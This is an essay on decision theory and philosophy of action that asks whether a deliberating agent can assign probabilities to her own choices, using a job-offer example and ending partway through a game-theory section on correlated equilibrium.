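# Modelling an Agent's Uncertainty About Its Own Choices from the Outside

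## What it means to be uncertain about one's own choice

Decision theory studies how a person's beliefs and values should together determine what she does. Most of its problems concern uncertainty about the world. Someone who has not yet made up her mind is also uncertain about what she will do, and it is much less obvious how a formal model should treat that uncertainty. Suppose Ada has a job offer and must answer by Friday. A friend who has known her for years thinks she will probably accept and, when asked for a number, gives a probability of 0.7. When the friend asks Ada, she says she doesn't know yet.

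Ada and her friend are both uncertain whether Ada will take the job. The friend could become less uncertain by learning more, such as how Ada spoke about her current work last week. Ada can gather information too, but however much she gathers, she will still have to decide. Deciding ends her uncertainty, even if she has learned nothing new about the job. The friend can't settle the question by deciding, and can only investigate, try to persuade Ada, or wait.

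### Not knowing and not having decided

Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, calls the two conditions epistemic and agentive uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and agentive uncertainty comes from the agent's not having made full use of her power to decide. He tells them apart by rewording the sentence. "I am uncertain whether that book is a translation" means much the same as "I lack knowledge on whether it is a translation", while "I have not decided whether it is a translation" is absurd. For "I am uncertain whether I will read the book", the second rewording works and the first does not. People obscure the difference in everyday English when they say "I don't know if I'll read it" to mean that they haven't decided, as Ada does when she says "I don't know yet".

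The kind of uncertainty depends on the person as well as on the event. A student may be uncertain about a grade because they don't know it, while the teacher is uncertain because they haven't decided it. An outsider has no control over someone else's decision, so Hansson concludes that an outsider's uncertainty about it is always epistemic. The friend's 0.7 is therefore an ordinary estimate, even though Ada has not yet decided.

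Sometimes an agent cannot tell which sort of uncertainty she has. In Hansson's example, a person who has resolved to go to the gym twice a week wonders whether to buy a twelve-month card. She should buy it if her future visits are under her control now. If they aren't, she should predict her attendance as she would any other beginner's, and most beginners give up. Hansson finds no general rule for telling which case she is in. A secret agent who volunteers for a dangerous mission because she has decided never to talk under torture should instead have estimated how likely she was to talk. Someone in a bar who tells herself that she can't control what happens after a few drinks, and so needn't try, should have treated her later conduct as something to decide. Ada faces a similar question if she wonders whether she will put up with the commute through a second winter. Whether she will say yes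 on Friday is a clearer case because her control is not in doubt, and that is why it causes trouble for formal models.

### Predicting and deciding

In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Hieronymi (2026) explains the difference between Ada and her friend by distinguishing two questions. Anyone can ask whether Ada will take the job. Evidence of what is likely bears on that question, and the answer is a belief. Only Ada can settle whether to take the job, and her answer is an intention, on which the considerations for and against taking it bear. Either answer gives Ada a view of her future, but she reaches it by a different route. Hieronymi wants this distinction to replace a common explanation, which she traces to Kant, that Ada and her friend occupy different standpoints. On that explanation, the friend looks at Ada from outside, as one more thing in the world with causes and habits,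 while Ada looks out from the inside as she deliberates, and nobody can do both at once.

Believing that you will do something and deciding to do it cannot substitute for each other. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and truthfully tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief does not make you walk. To walk intentionally, you have to decide to walk at some point, and you will do so because of a reason to walk, such as the sunshine, and not because of the evidence that you will.

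A defender of standpoints could agree with this much. Hieronymi disputes a further claim, that a person cannot sensibly decide about something while regarding it as certain. Her counterexamples are what she calls happy cases, in which you predict that you will do just what you would have yourself do. In one, which is close to Ada's case, you are certain that you will take the job because you know what you care about and what you will find convincing, and your best friend is certain on the same grounds. You still have to make the decision, and it would be unreasonable not to.

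One objection is that a decision needs an open future, and a certain future isn't open. Hieronymi replies that "open" can mean either that the outcome depends on one's decision or that it is uncertain. Ada must regard the outcome as depending on her decision, but she can still be certain of the outcome if she is certain of her decision. An outcome can also be uncertain without depending on a decision. For example, a person may have a genetic condition that carries a 30% chance of a terminal illness, and nothing she does will alter that chance.

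The other objection is harder to meet. Perhaps anyone who is certain, based on the reasons for taking the job, that she'll take it has already decided to. Hieronymi answers with an example about testimony. Suppose Ada's friend is sure that she will accept, and Ada trusts the friend's judgement of her but does not yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects her to. She believes that she will accept but hasn't decided to. As she works through the reasons and finds them more convincing, her trust in the forecast should only rise. This seems right, and if a person can deliberate while certain of a forecast, it should be no harder to deliberate with a forecast of 0.7. But in this example the forecast agrees with where Ada's reasons lead. If the friend predicted that Ada would decline out of timidity, when Ada thinks she ought to accept, the forecast and her reasons would point to different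 choices. Hieronymi blames the trouble in such cases on this mismatch, a familiar kind of weakness, and not on self-prediction itself. Her argument doesn't settle whether a forecast that Ada holds in this way plays any role in a formal account of her choice.

### Beliefs and values as numbers

Formal accounts start by assigning numbers to belief and value. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains that Frank Ramsey, who worked out the idea in the 1920s, took a person's degree of belief to be the extent to which she is prepared to act on it. He used bets as his model of acting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that Ada will accept regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she does.

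An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to measure it, which uses lotteries. Suppose the best outcome for Ada, with a utility of 1, is to join the new team and see it thrive, and the worst, with a utility of 0, is to join and see it fold within the year. The utility of staying where she is lies between the two. If she would be equally content with staying and with a lottery that gave her a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, then staying has a utility of 0.5.

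The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Ada's credence is 0.6 that the team will thrive if she joins it. So:

- Accept: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- Decline: 0.5

The standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, and Ada should accept.

The friend's 0.7 isn't in this sum, because Ada used a credence about the team and none about herself. But the friend can use the same sum to reach 0.7. Suppose the friend knows Ada's credence about the team and takes her to maximise expected utility, but isn't sure how much she values staying put. If the friend is 70% confident that Ada's figure for staying is below 0.6, the friend should be 70% confident that she will accept. Ada herself may still be deciding how much she values staying.

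An act credence is an agent's credence that she will take one of the options she is now choosing between. Whether a theory needs act credences depends in part on how it handles the link between acts and outcomes. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good a world the agent should expect if she learned that she does the act. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) puts it, the agent picks the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. Its rival, causal decision theory, ranks acts by what the agent expects them to bring about, so it gives an act no credit for being a sign of a good outcome that it does nothing to produce.

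The two rules agree about Ada's job, as they do about most decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a case where they disagree. Two people in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose they are psychological twins who know that they think alike. If one twin cooperates, that is strong evidence that the other does too, so the evidential rule favours cooperating. But neither twin's choice influences the other's, so the causal rule favours not cooperating.

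The evidential rule also brings in act credences indirectly, through the definition of conditional probability. Textbooks define the probability of a state S given an act A as P(S and A) divided by P(A), and when A is the agent's own act, P(A) is an act credence. One need not accept this definition, though. Liu and Price point out that Ramsey thought a person could have a degree of belief in an outcome given an act without having any definite degree of belief in the act.

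### Agents outside and inside the world

Ada's calculation takes her two options as given and works out what follows from each. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent dualistic when the whole model is built this way, with the agent and the environment separate and only actions and observations passing between them. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game that turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. He looks for the presses that score best, and he doesn't need to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

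Emmy, their other character, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the environment she is trying to improve. Her body and her reasoning are made of the same stuff as everything else, so a full description of her world includes what she does, and her own choice is, for her, "just another fact about the environment". Meulemans and colleagues conclude that an agent that models a world with itself in it has to predict its own actions along with everything else, and starts out uncertain about both.

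Real people are in Emmy's position. Ada's friend already pictures her as part of the world, along with her habits, her history and her coming decision, but the friend isn't the one making the choice. The difficulty Demski and Garrabrant describe arises when an agent pictures herself this way. Only one of her possible acts will ever happen, so it is unclear what it means to say that she chose it because it was better than the others. This difficulty is severe for programs that can reason about their own code.

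### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An observer can assign probabilities to Ada's choice, and hardly anyone disputes this. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that agents may have credences about their own acts, and he notes that his opponents also allow onlookers to have credences about what an agent will choose. Knowing how Ada reasons gives her friend a good basis for a forecast, and the friend can make one without denying that she is free.

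Can Ada hold those probabilities herself while she is choosing? Liu and Price use the same number when they ask whether an agent can believe it 70% probable that she will do something while she chooses whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and some later writers say no, because they think deliberation excludes prediction. Hájek finds their view surprising because a deliberating agent is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so she should at least be permitted a probability. In his example, which is close to Ada's, you are weighing offers from two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. Your probability of going there would naturally rise at once, although you are still undecided.

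Something does rise in that case, but it is not obviously a belief, and it might be the strength of your leaning towards that university. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is over wording, since some authors count a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and others don't. They also show how easily a model can fill in the missing probabilities. In their example, a digital assistant estimates the agent's next actions from his purchases and dinner reservations, and the model uses the assistant's probabilities wherever the agent has none. The combined system then has credences about the agent's present options, though the agent has formed no opinion. Whether "the agent" can have act credences therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent.

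Even if Ada can hold the 0.7, it may not describe what she is uncertain about. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a marathon. You have an 80% chance of getting a starting place in a lottery and, if you get one and nothing outside you interferes, an 80% chance of running. A well-informed bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but you can't treat them alike, because running is up to you and getting a place is not. If you treat your running as a chance event, they argue, you end up committed to something like "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which is an odd thought for someone who plans to run. Similarly, Ada can weigh the 0.4 chance that the team folds as a risk, but not the 0.3 chance that she declines, because she is still deciding whether to decline. Ramsey had the same contrast in mind when he wrote that an agent's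 own act is "within our power to make true or false".

Marušić and Schwenkler think the runner should treat the bookmaker's odds as a measure of how hard the marathon is, and train accordingly, but not as grounds for predicting what she will do. Hieronymi disagrees, holding that the runner can use the evidence for prediction as well as planning. Hieronymi's position seems more stable. Marušić and Schwenkler themselves grant that a 20% chance of failure can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run, and it is hard to see how it could unless it was evidence, for her too, about what she will do. Still, Hieronymi's own distinction gives some support to the thought behind the marathon case. If whether Ada will accept and whether to accept are different questions, then a probability that she will accept does not measure how far she has got in deciding whether to. One can consistently say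 that Ada may hold the 0.7 and that it does not describe her indecision.

### Four tests for a model of the agent

A formal model of someone like Ada can be correct about one of these questions without addressing the others, and two models with the same equations can represent different things. Four tests help to distinguish such models. The friend's estimate, which is about the simplest model possible, illustrates what each test identifies.

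1. Whose probabilities are they? The 0.7 belongs to the friend. It would be a mistake to read it as Ada's own credence just because it is a probability of something Ada does.

2. Where does the list of options come from? The friend considered two, accepting and declining. Ada might ask for a later start date, and then the friend's list was wrong. Alexei's options are the buttons on his controller, fixed before he starts to play. For an embedded agent nothing so convenient marks off the acts she could do from the one she will do.

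3. Could the agent adopt the model without upsetting it? If the friend tells Ada about the 0.7, she may find it encouraging and become more likely to accept, or she may resent being so easy to read. An estimate that was accurate while the friend kept it private can stop being accurate once Ada believes it.

4. What does the model leave out? The friend's number contains nothing about what speaks for the job, and nothing to mark the fact that Ada can end the uncertainty by deciding. For a friend who only wants to know whether to plan a farewell party, that is no loss. Ada could not decide by it.

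## Leaving the agent's own act out of the model

Ada's sum in favour of accepting used one credence, 0.6 that the team would thrive, and no credence about what she herself would do. The statistician Leonard Savage built this omission into decision theory in 1954, in the framework that most later work adopted. A state, in Savage's sense, is a way the world might be that the agent cannot influence. A consequence is what she ends up with. An act is a function from states to consequences, which means a rule that assigns exactly one consequence to every state. Ada's decision fits into a small table, with utilities in brackets:

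| | The team would thrive (credence 0.6) | The team would fold (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A place on a thriving team (1) | A place on a team that folds (0) |
| Decline | Her present job (0.5) | Her present job (0.5) |

Each row is an act. P(s) is Ada's credence in state s, f(s) is the consequence of act f in that state, and V is the utility of a consequence. The expected utility of f is the sum of P(s) × V(f(s)) over all states, which is 0.6 for accepting and 0.5 for declining, as before.

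Ada has credences in the columns and in groups of columns, which Savage called events. "Ada accepts" is a row. Someone could try to make it an event by splitting each state in two, according to whether she accepts. But the row for declining would then need an entry under "the team would thrive and Ada accepts", and no consequence can go there, because she can't decline in a world where she accepts. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, explains why a different choice of states would not help. If every state settled what Ada does, there would be no state in which to compare her acts, which is the purpose of the table. Some states must therefore leave her act open, so "Ada accepts" is not equivalent to any group of states and has no probability.

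Many outcomes also have no overall probability in the model. Ada's credence that she will see the team fold from the inside is 0.4 if she accepts and 0 if she declines, but the table has no overall figure for it. Elliott's example is eating dinner tomorrow. Most people are nearly certain that they will, but it depends partly on what they do, so Savage's probabilities don't cover it.

The list of acts also includes more than the table shows. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities represents her as maximising expected utility. The simplest version of the proof treats every function from states to consequences as an act and requires Ada to have preferences among all of them. One of these functions gives her a place on a thriving team in the state where the team folds, which she could not bring about.

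Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, stresses that Savage was limiting which propositions have a probability, and which a utility, within one decision problem, not dividing the world into three kinds of thing. The same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. When Ada's friend is deciding whether to plan a farewell party, "Ada accepts" is a state that heads a column in the friend's table, with probability 0.7, but in Ada's own table it is an act and heads a row.

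It may seem artificial to assume that Ada cannot influence the states, since the team may be more likely to thrive if she joins. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, prefers a more general model by Peter Fishburn, which merges states into consequences and gives the agent a separate set of credences about consequences for each act. Ada might think the team has a 0.6 chance of thriving with her and a 0.4 chance without her. She can use these probabilities to rank her options without having any credence that she will join, so the model can leave out that credence even when her acts affect the world.

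### The case for a ban

Spohn turned the omission into a requirement. No adequate decision model, he argued, may contain probabilities for the agent's own acts, either openly or by implication. (He exempts trivial cases, such as the probability that Ada accepts given that she accepts.) "By implication" makes this a strong requirement, because a credence about anything that depends on the act can fix a credence about the act. Suppose Ada thinks she is 90% likely to move house if she accepts and 10% likely if she declines. If she also had an overall credence of 0.66 that she will move, the probability calculus would give:

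P(accept) = (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7

So Spohn has to forbid the 0.66 as well. Hájek thinks the ban rules out implausibly much. In one of his examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. Under the ban, he is not allowed to have a credence that she will worry while he is still deliberating.

People do talk as if their own acts had probabilities. In Spohn's example, someone says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes him to mean that the circumstances in which he would wear them are unlikely: the temperature probably won't rise above 20 degrees, nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to do it, and winter shorts are unlikely to come into fashion. The remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on. This reading fits Ada's friend,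 who could reach 0.7 by estimating how much Ada values her present job.

Levi defends a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options, and the strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

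Levi corrects both. Ada may be certain that she will either accept or decline, so at least one prediction about her choice can harmlessly have probability 1. He also objects that a probability of 0 doesn't always mean impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to converge to one half. Levi's weak thesis requires only that each option be a serious possibility for Ada, meaning that it is consistent with everything she is certain of. His strong thesis forbids Ada to have a credence in any prediction of her choice, except 1 for "one of these" and 0 for "none of these". Hieronymi's happy cases count against even the corrected weak thesis, because in them Ada is certain that she will take the job and still has to decide.

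Levi calls act credences a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, but he does not say that a deliberating agent cannot have them or that having them is incoherent in itself. His ban also does not extend to choices the agent will face later, so Ada may have a credence today about whether she will resign next year.

Levi and Rabinowicz disagree about how much the thesis rules out. Levi thinks it rules out several rival theories, including Richard Jeffrey's, which assigns probabilities to both acts and states. He thinks it also rules out a result in game theory by Robert Aumann that requires players to assign probabilities to their own moves. Rabinowicz replies that evidential decision theory could work with credences conditional on acts, though he concedes that Jeffrey's original version would need rebuilding.

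### Betting on oneself

The best-known argument for the ban relies on Ramsey's way of measuring credences by bets. If Ada has a credence that she will refuse the job, it should fix the odds at which she will buy a ticket that pays out if she refuses. Those odds should be the same whether the prize is large or small, provided that each extra dollar matters equally to her across that range.

Rescaling her utilities makes them easier to combine with bets. Multiplying each by 50 and subtracting 20 leaves her preferences unchanged and makes accepting worth 10 and refusing worth 5. Bets pay in the same units. One ticket costs 2 and pays 10 if she refuses. Another, at the same odds, costs 0.20 and pays 1 if she refuses.

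| | No ticket | Ticket costing 2 | Ticket costing 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 8 | 9.80 |
| Refuse | 5 | 13 | 5.80 |

If offered the larger ticket, Ada does best to buy it and refuse the job, for a total of 13. If offered the smaller one, she does best to decline it and accept the job. Each ticket costs a fifth of its prize, so someone with a credence above 0.2 that Ada will refuse the job would buy both, and someone with a credence below 0.2 would buy neither. Ada buys the larger ticket and declines the smaller, so no credence fits what she does.

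Now suppose a ticket costs 90 and pays 98 if Ada refuses. Buying it and refusing is again worth 13, so she buys it, although the price is about 92% of the prize. She looks only at the net gain, because refusing with the ticket beats accepting without it whenever that gain is more than 5. Her friend, whose credence that she will refuse is 0.3, would buy both of the cheaper tickets but reject this one.

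Rabinowicz finds that this argument relies on the unstated assumption that Ada is certain she will refuse if she buys. If she has some doubt, and her credence that she would refuse after buying is q, then buying the ticket that costs 2 is worth 13q + 8(1 − q). That is more than the 10 she can get by accepting without a ticket only if q is above 0.4. For the ticket that costs 90, q has to be above about 0.97, because accepting after she has bought it would leave her with −80. So if she has any doubt at all, the price of the ticket matters again. Spohn can't simply suppose that she has no doubt, because even the weak thesis forbids her from being sure of what she will do, and she would be sure of that if she were sure of choosing rationally and could work out which choice is rational.

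Rabinowicz repairs the argument so that it no longer needs certainty. Before anyone offers Ada a ticket, she has little reason to think she will refuse. Once someone offers her the ticket that costs 2, refusing becomes likely. The offer therefore changes the probability that her response was meant to reveal. A betting rate is a disposition she should have whether or not anyone offers her a bet, so no betting rate can correspond to this probability.

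In this form the argument may apply too widely, because a bet on whether Ada will take the train to work next winter would also give her a motive, and few people want to conclude that she can't have a credence about next winter. Rabinowicz considers a way out in which she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so it can't influence her later. This doesn't help with Friday's choice if she has to decide about the ticket and the job at the same moment, because she has no time to forget.

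He accepts that if a credence is just a betting rate, a deliberating agent has no credences about her present options. But he takes this as a reason to give up the definition. Offering her a bet may change the credence it is meant to measure, but she can still have a credence, just as water has a temperature even if the thermometer warms it.

Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not change Ada's motives. She agrees to trade a ticket at a stated price, with no idea whether the other party will choose to have her buy it or sell it. Suppose the ticket pays 10 if she refuses, and her credence that she will refuse is 0.3. At price C, buying is worth 3 − C to her and selling is worth C − 3. If she judges the bet by the worse of the two, she will accept it only at a price of exactly 3, which reveals her credence of 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty about the other party is very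 rare, and that she should reject the bet under a different rule for choosing under uncertainty, such as Levi's own. An act credence could therefore have some connection with betting, but nobody could use this bet in practice to find out what Ada thinks.

### Levi's argument from empty rules

Levi also uses bets, but he asks what Ada would pay for a ticket on the act she prefers. Suppose the ticket pays 1 if she accepts. Accepting is worth 10 to her without the ticket and 11 minus the price with it. At any price up to 1, buying the ticket and accepting is at least as good as accepting without it, and better than refusing. So she should be willing to pay up to 1, which is the most the ticket can pay out. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will accept, so refusing is no longer a serious possibility for her and, by the weak thesis, is not an option.

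The same reasoning applies to every decision, so an agent's only options would always be the rational ones, and rules of rational choice would never exclude an option. Levi grants that this isn't a contradiction, but he thinks it would make any worthwhile theory of rational choice impossible. He avoids this result by giving up act credences.

Rabinowicz answers with the example of a motorist behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he is not willing to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Likewise, Ada may be happy to accept the job and buy the ticket, but wary of the ticket if she doubts that she will accept. Levi replies that she can have no such doubts, since accepting the job and buying the ticket is by hypothesis an option she can simply choose. If she considers the ticket on its own, she has stopped deliberating about the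 job and is free to make predictions.

Levi and Rabinowicz disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both say that any betting rate Ada has while she is choosing does not show how probable she thinks it is that she will accept. Levi concludes that a credence about her choice would have no function, while Rabinowicz thinks she can have one that ordinary bets can't measure.

Hájek attacks other steps. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself rarely justifies that much confidence. Even if she is certain, she may still need to deliberate to find out which choice is rational. If an ideal reasoner sees the answer at once, Hájek says, then it is rationality that crowds out deliberation. He also distinguishes being sure that one won't do something from being unable to do it, since a diner who is certain that she will order the red wine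 can still order the white.

Hájek's point about not yet knowing applies to Ada. She is still working out how much she values staying, whereas the table gives her utilities as fixed numbers, which would leave her only arithmetic to do. Until she has worked it out, she can be sure that she will choose well without being sure what she will choose.

### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn also has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. Ada picks the act with the highest expected utility, and calculating that utility doesn't involve the probability that she will pick the act. Whether accepting is given a probability of 0.7 or 0.1, the recommendation is the same. Her choices and preferences, which decision theorists use to infer credences, also can't reveal this probability. Spohn concludes that it makes no sense to attribute one to her.

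Rabinowicz has several answers. Suppose that last month Ada had a credence that she would accept an offer like this one, based on her past choices. On Friday she still has the same evidence. If the credence does no harm, it is hard to see why she should lose it. It may even save her effort, since she need not think hard about an option that looks unattractive and that she thinks she is very unlikely to take. And in some decisions, an agent who notices that she is leaning towards an act gains evidence about the world, which can make the act more or less attractive to her.

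Elliott points out that Savage's framework also has no use for the utilities of states, because the agent can't influence which state obtains. But people clearly do prefer some states to others, so a quantity can exist even if a calculation leaves it out. Ada, for example, may hope that the team thrives whether or not she joins it.

Spohn replied privately to Rabinowicz that these uses belong to the process of deliberation, and that decision theory is not a theory of that process. This is a fair account of Savage's table, which compares options for someone whose beliefs and values are already settled. But it also weakens the ban, because if the table leaves out deliberation, Ada may still have a probability while deliberating that is missing from the table.

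### Freedom and self-prediction

Some people accept the ban because predicting oneself seems to conflict with regarding oneself as free. Hájek discusses the philosopher Jennie Louise's version of this thought. In her version, Ada has to suppose that she can act on her reasons in order to deliberate. She can't coherently suppose this while also regarding herself as an object at the mercy of causes outside her control, which predicting her own choice apparently requires.

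Hájek denies that prediction requires this. Ada's friend can predict her choice by imagining being in her place and weighing the reasons as she would, and this prediction relies on Ada being an agent. If the friend can predict Ada's choice without denying her freedom, Ada can too.

He answers Huw Price in a similar way. Price has argued that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose, and that her authority over her own acts overrides any mere prediction. But Ada remembers how she has chosen before, and she will notice a slight inclination towards accepting before anyone else can, so she seems to have more evidence than her friend. If she also has special authority over her choice, that looks like a reason for her to have a credence and for her friend to defer to it.

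Rabinowicz makes a related point about control, that Ada can be certain that whatever she decides will happen and still be uncertain what she will decide. These replies seem to show that a person who regards herself as free can also have a credence about what she will do, but they don't settle how she should use it.

### Resolutions one may not keep

Hájek begins his treatment of agency with a parody of someone appealing vaguely to agency, free will and perhaps Kant. Vavova objects in *Deliberation and prediction* that he misses the most plausible version of the thesis and the reason for wanting it. She finds his examples, such as choosing a wine, too easy. Her own example is a person who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon. Believing that she will persist goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it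 is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to. She seems to have to choose between irrationality, insincerity and giving up on anything difficult. Vavova sees the same problem for a woman starting out in philosophy who knows how few women hold full-time posts.

Vavova argues that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. A runner who bet against herself as she would bet against a lottery ticket would be treating something that is up to her as if it weren't, and might bring about her own failure. But an agent shouldn't ignore the odds either. A smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try to do it alone, in the most stressful month of the year. Vavova thinks the smoker can keep a credence about success, so her probabilities need not have a gap, but Vavova only sketches how to formalise this. In one sketch, the agent's credence that she will fail is lower than the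 chance of failure that her evidence indicates. Vavova admits that this violates a standard principle that credences should match known chances. In another, the agent treats statistics about her own choices as weaker evidence than statistics about a lottery.

Marušić and Schwenkler are less willing to use such figures in the decision. Suppose the runner can train alone, join a group at a gym, or join the group and pay for a trainer. She thinks she is 80% likely to run the race if she joins the group. According to decision theory, she should use that 0.8 just as Ada uses the 0.6 for the team. Marušić and Schwenkler object that the 0.8 is a prediction of something that is up to her.

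They explain the difference with two things that could keep her at home. An injured ankle would give her a reason not to run, so she can sensibly decide to run unless she is injured. Merely wanting to stay in bed would give her no such reason, and "I'll run unless I don't feel like it" is hardly a decision. Her reasoning about whether to run is supposed to settle whether she runs, whereas her reasoning about whether a politician will enter a race has to match a fact that is independent of it. So she can properly decide to run without enough evidence that she will. She may not know that she will run, just as someone who has done a long calculation correctly may not know the answer if she has often made mistakes in them.

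This is a convincing account of what a decision is, but a less convincing reason to keep the 0.8 out of her planning. She has to judge whether the trainer is worth the fee, which she can hardly do without estimating how much the trainer would improve her chances. These cases also differ from the one Levi and Spohn had in mind. Running a marathon takes months of further choices, and Levi allows an agent to have credences about choices she will face later. Ada, by contrast, only has to say yes on Friday to accept the job. Vavova's puzzle would arise for her if she resolved to put up with the commute for five years.

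### Looking through the question

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the ban on different grounds, which do apply to Friday's choice. They start from an observation that Richard Moran developed from the work of Roy Edgley. If a friend asks Ada whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than examining her own mind, though the question was about her belief. Moran calls such questions transparent, because a person looks through the question about herself to a question about the world. He thinks the same is true of action. When someone asks Ada what she will do on Friday, she normally answers by considering whether the job is worth taking.

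Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a small hotel. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After a week of his wrong predictions, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still making up his mind, he can't treat the second question as separate from the first, because he can answer both only by deciding.

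This would explain why Ada might lack a credence that her friend has, even though she knows more about herself. Only she can come to know what she will do by deciding. According to Liu and Price, while she is doing that, she can't also come to know it from evidence. They don't object to credences that she reaches by tentative deliberation, such as calling it 70% likely that she will accept because she is leaning towards accepting.

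Hájek also objects that, on the view he opposes, Ada's credence disappears when she starts deliberating and reappears when she finishes, although usually only evidence should change a credence. Liu and Price reply by comparing Ada with a detective who was 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler did it, and who is now pacing the garden, thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to report that she is now 75% confident. She has suspended her old credence and hasn't yet formed a new one, as happens to anyone who takes time to think. The comparison suggests that such gaps are harmless, but it doesn't show that deliberation must produce one, because the detective could still say, half-way round the garden, how confident she was.

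The argument therefore depends on transparency, and Hieronymi's example of the trusted friend causes some trouble for it. Ada's friend is sure that she will accept, so Ada believes it too, on the basis of this evidence about herself, while she is still deliberating about whether to accept. Liu and Price can say that her belief is like a record of an earlier credence, which she may keep as long as she doesn't use it in deciding. If they allow that, however, the ban no longer prevents her from having a credence about her choice while she deliberates, only from using it to decide.

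### Three things "credence" can mean

Liu and Price reach a similar conclusion in their work on Ramsey. They argue that the ban holds if one defines credence by what a person is prepared to do, as Ramsey did, but fails under a trivial extension of his model.

If a credence is a betting rate, the betting argument succeeds, and Ada has no credence that she will accept. Rabinowicz concedes this, and Levi says that his own argument depends on the same definition. If a credence is a number that helps her rank her current options, Spohn's argument from uselessness succeeds. James Joyce, who lets a deliberating agent have beliefs about her own act, agrees that she shouldn't reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". But a credence can also be the degree of confidence that her evidence supports, and neither these two arguments nor the appeal to freedom shows that she lacks a credence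 in this sense. Transparency shows at most that she doesn't consult it while deciding.

The same distinction affects how to read Savage's table. Elliott notes that a set of probabilities can describe someone's beliefs completely or partially. As a complete description, the table implies that Ada has no opinion about whether she will accept, which is probably false in the evidential sense. As a partial description, it leaves open whether she has one. Elliott isn't satisfied with the partial reading if it is combined with the idea that preferences alone determine a person's credences. Ada's credence about the team would then consist in her preferences among acts, while her credence about accepting the job would have to consist in something else. He sees no good reason why two beliefs of the same person should need such different explanations.

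## The outside analyst's model in game theory

In Savage's table, only one person chooses. Ada's act is a row, and whatever other people do belongs in the columns. This works well as long as nobody else is trying to guess what Ada will do. If someone is, her act is a column in that person's table, and to predict what that person will do, she has to consider how probable that person thinks her act is.

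In Aumann's (1987) *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, a state of the world specifies what every player does, and every player has probabilities for the states. Ada therefore has a probability for her own act as well as for everyone else's. Aumann was rejecting game theorists' traditional view that probabilities apply only to events no rational person controls, such as the weather, and that the choices of rational players require a notion of equilibrium instead.

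### A game between two candidates

Suppose the firm has made offers to both Ada and a man called Ben. Each must tell the firm, without consulting the other, whether to insist on leading the new team. Insisting is "daring" and not insisting is "yielding". If both yield, they share the lead. If only one dares, that person leads and the other assists. If both dare, the firm withdraws both offers. Game theorists call a game with this structure Chicken. Ada's utility comes first in each cell:

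| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ada yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ada dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, called the mixed equilibrium, each player uses a private random device to yield with probability 2/3. If Ben does this, Ada expects 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 from yielding and 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 from daring, so she can't do better by changing her strategy. But because the two devices are independent, there is a 1/9 chance that both players dare and lose their offers.

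Aumann asks why anyone should expect players to end up in a Nash equilibrium. Ada and Ben will each do their part only if they expect the other to. Aumann also doubts that serious people settle important decisions by tossing coins. In the mixed equilibrium, both acts are equally good for Ada, so she has no reason of her own to randomise. Her randomising only keeps Ben from changing what he does.

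### Following advice

Suppose a recruiter draws one of three cards at random. The cards read "both yield", "Ada yields, Ben dares" and "Ada dares, Ben yields". The recruiter privately tells each candidate only that candidate's part. Both candidates know which cards are in the pack.

If the recruiter tells Ada to yield, the card is one of the first two, and Ben is equally likely to yield or dare. Assuming that he follows his advice, she expects:

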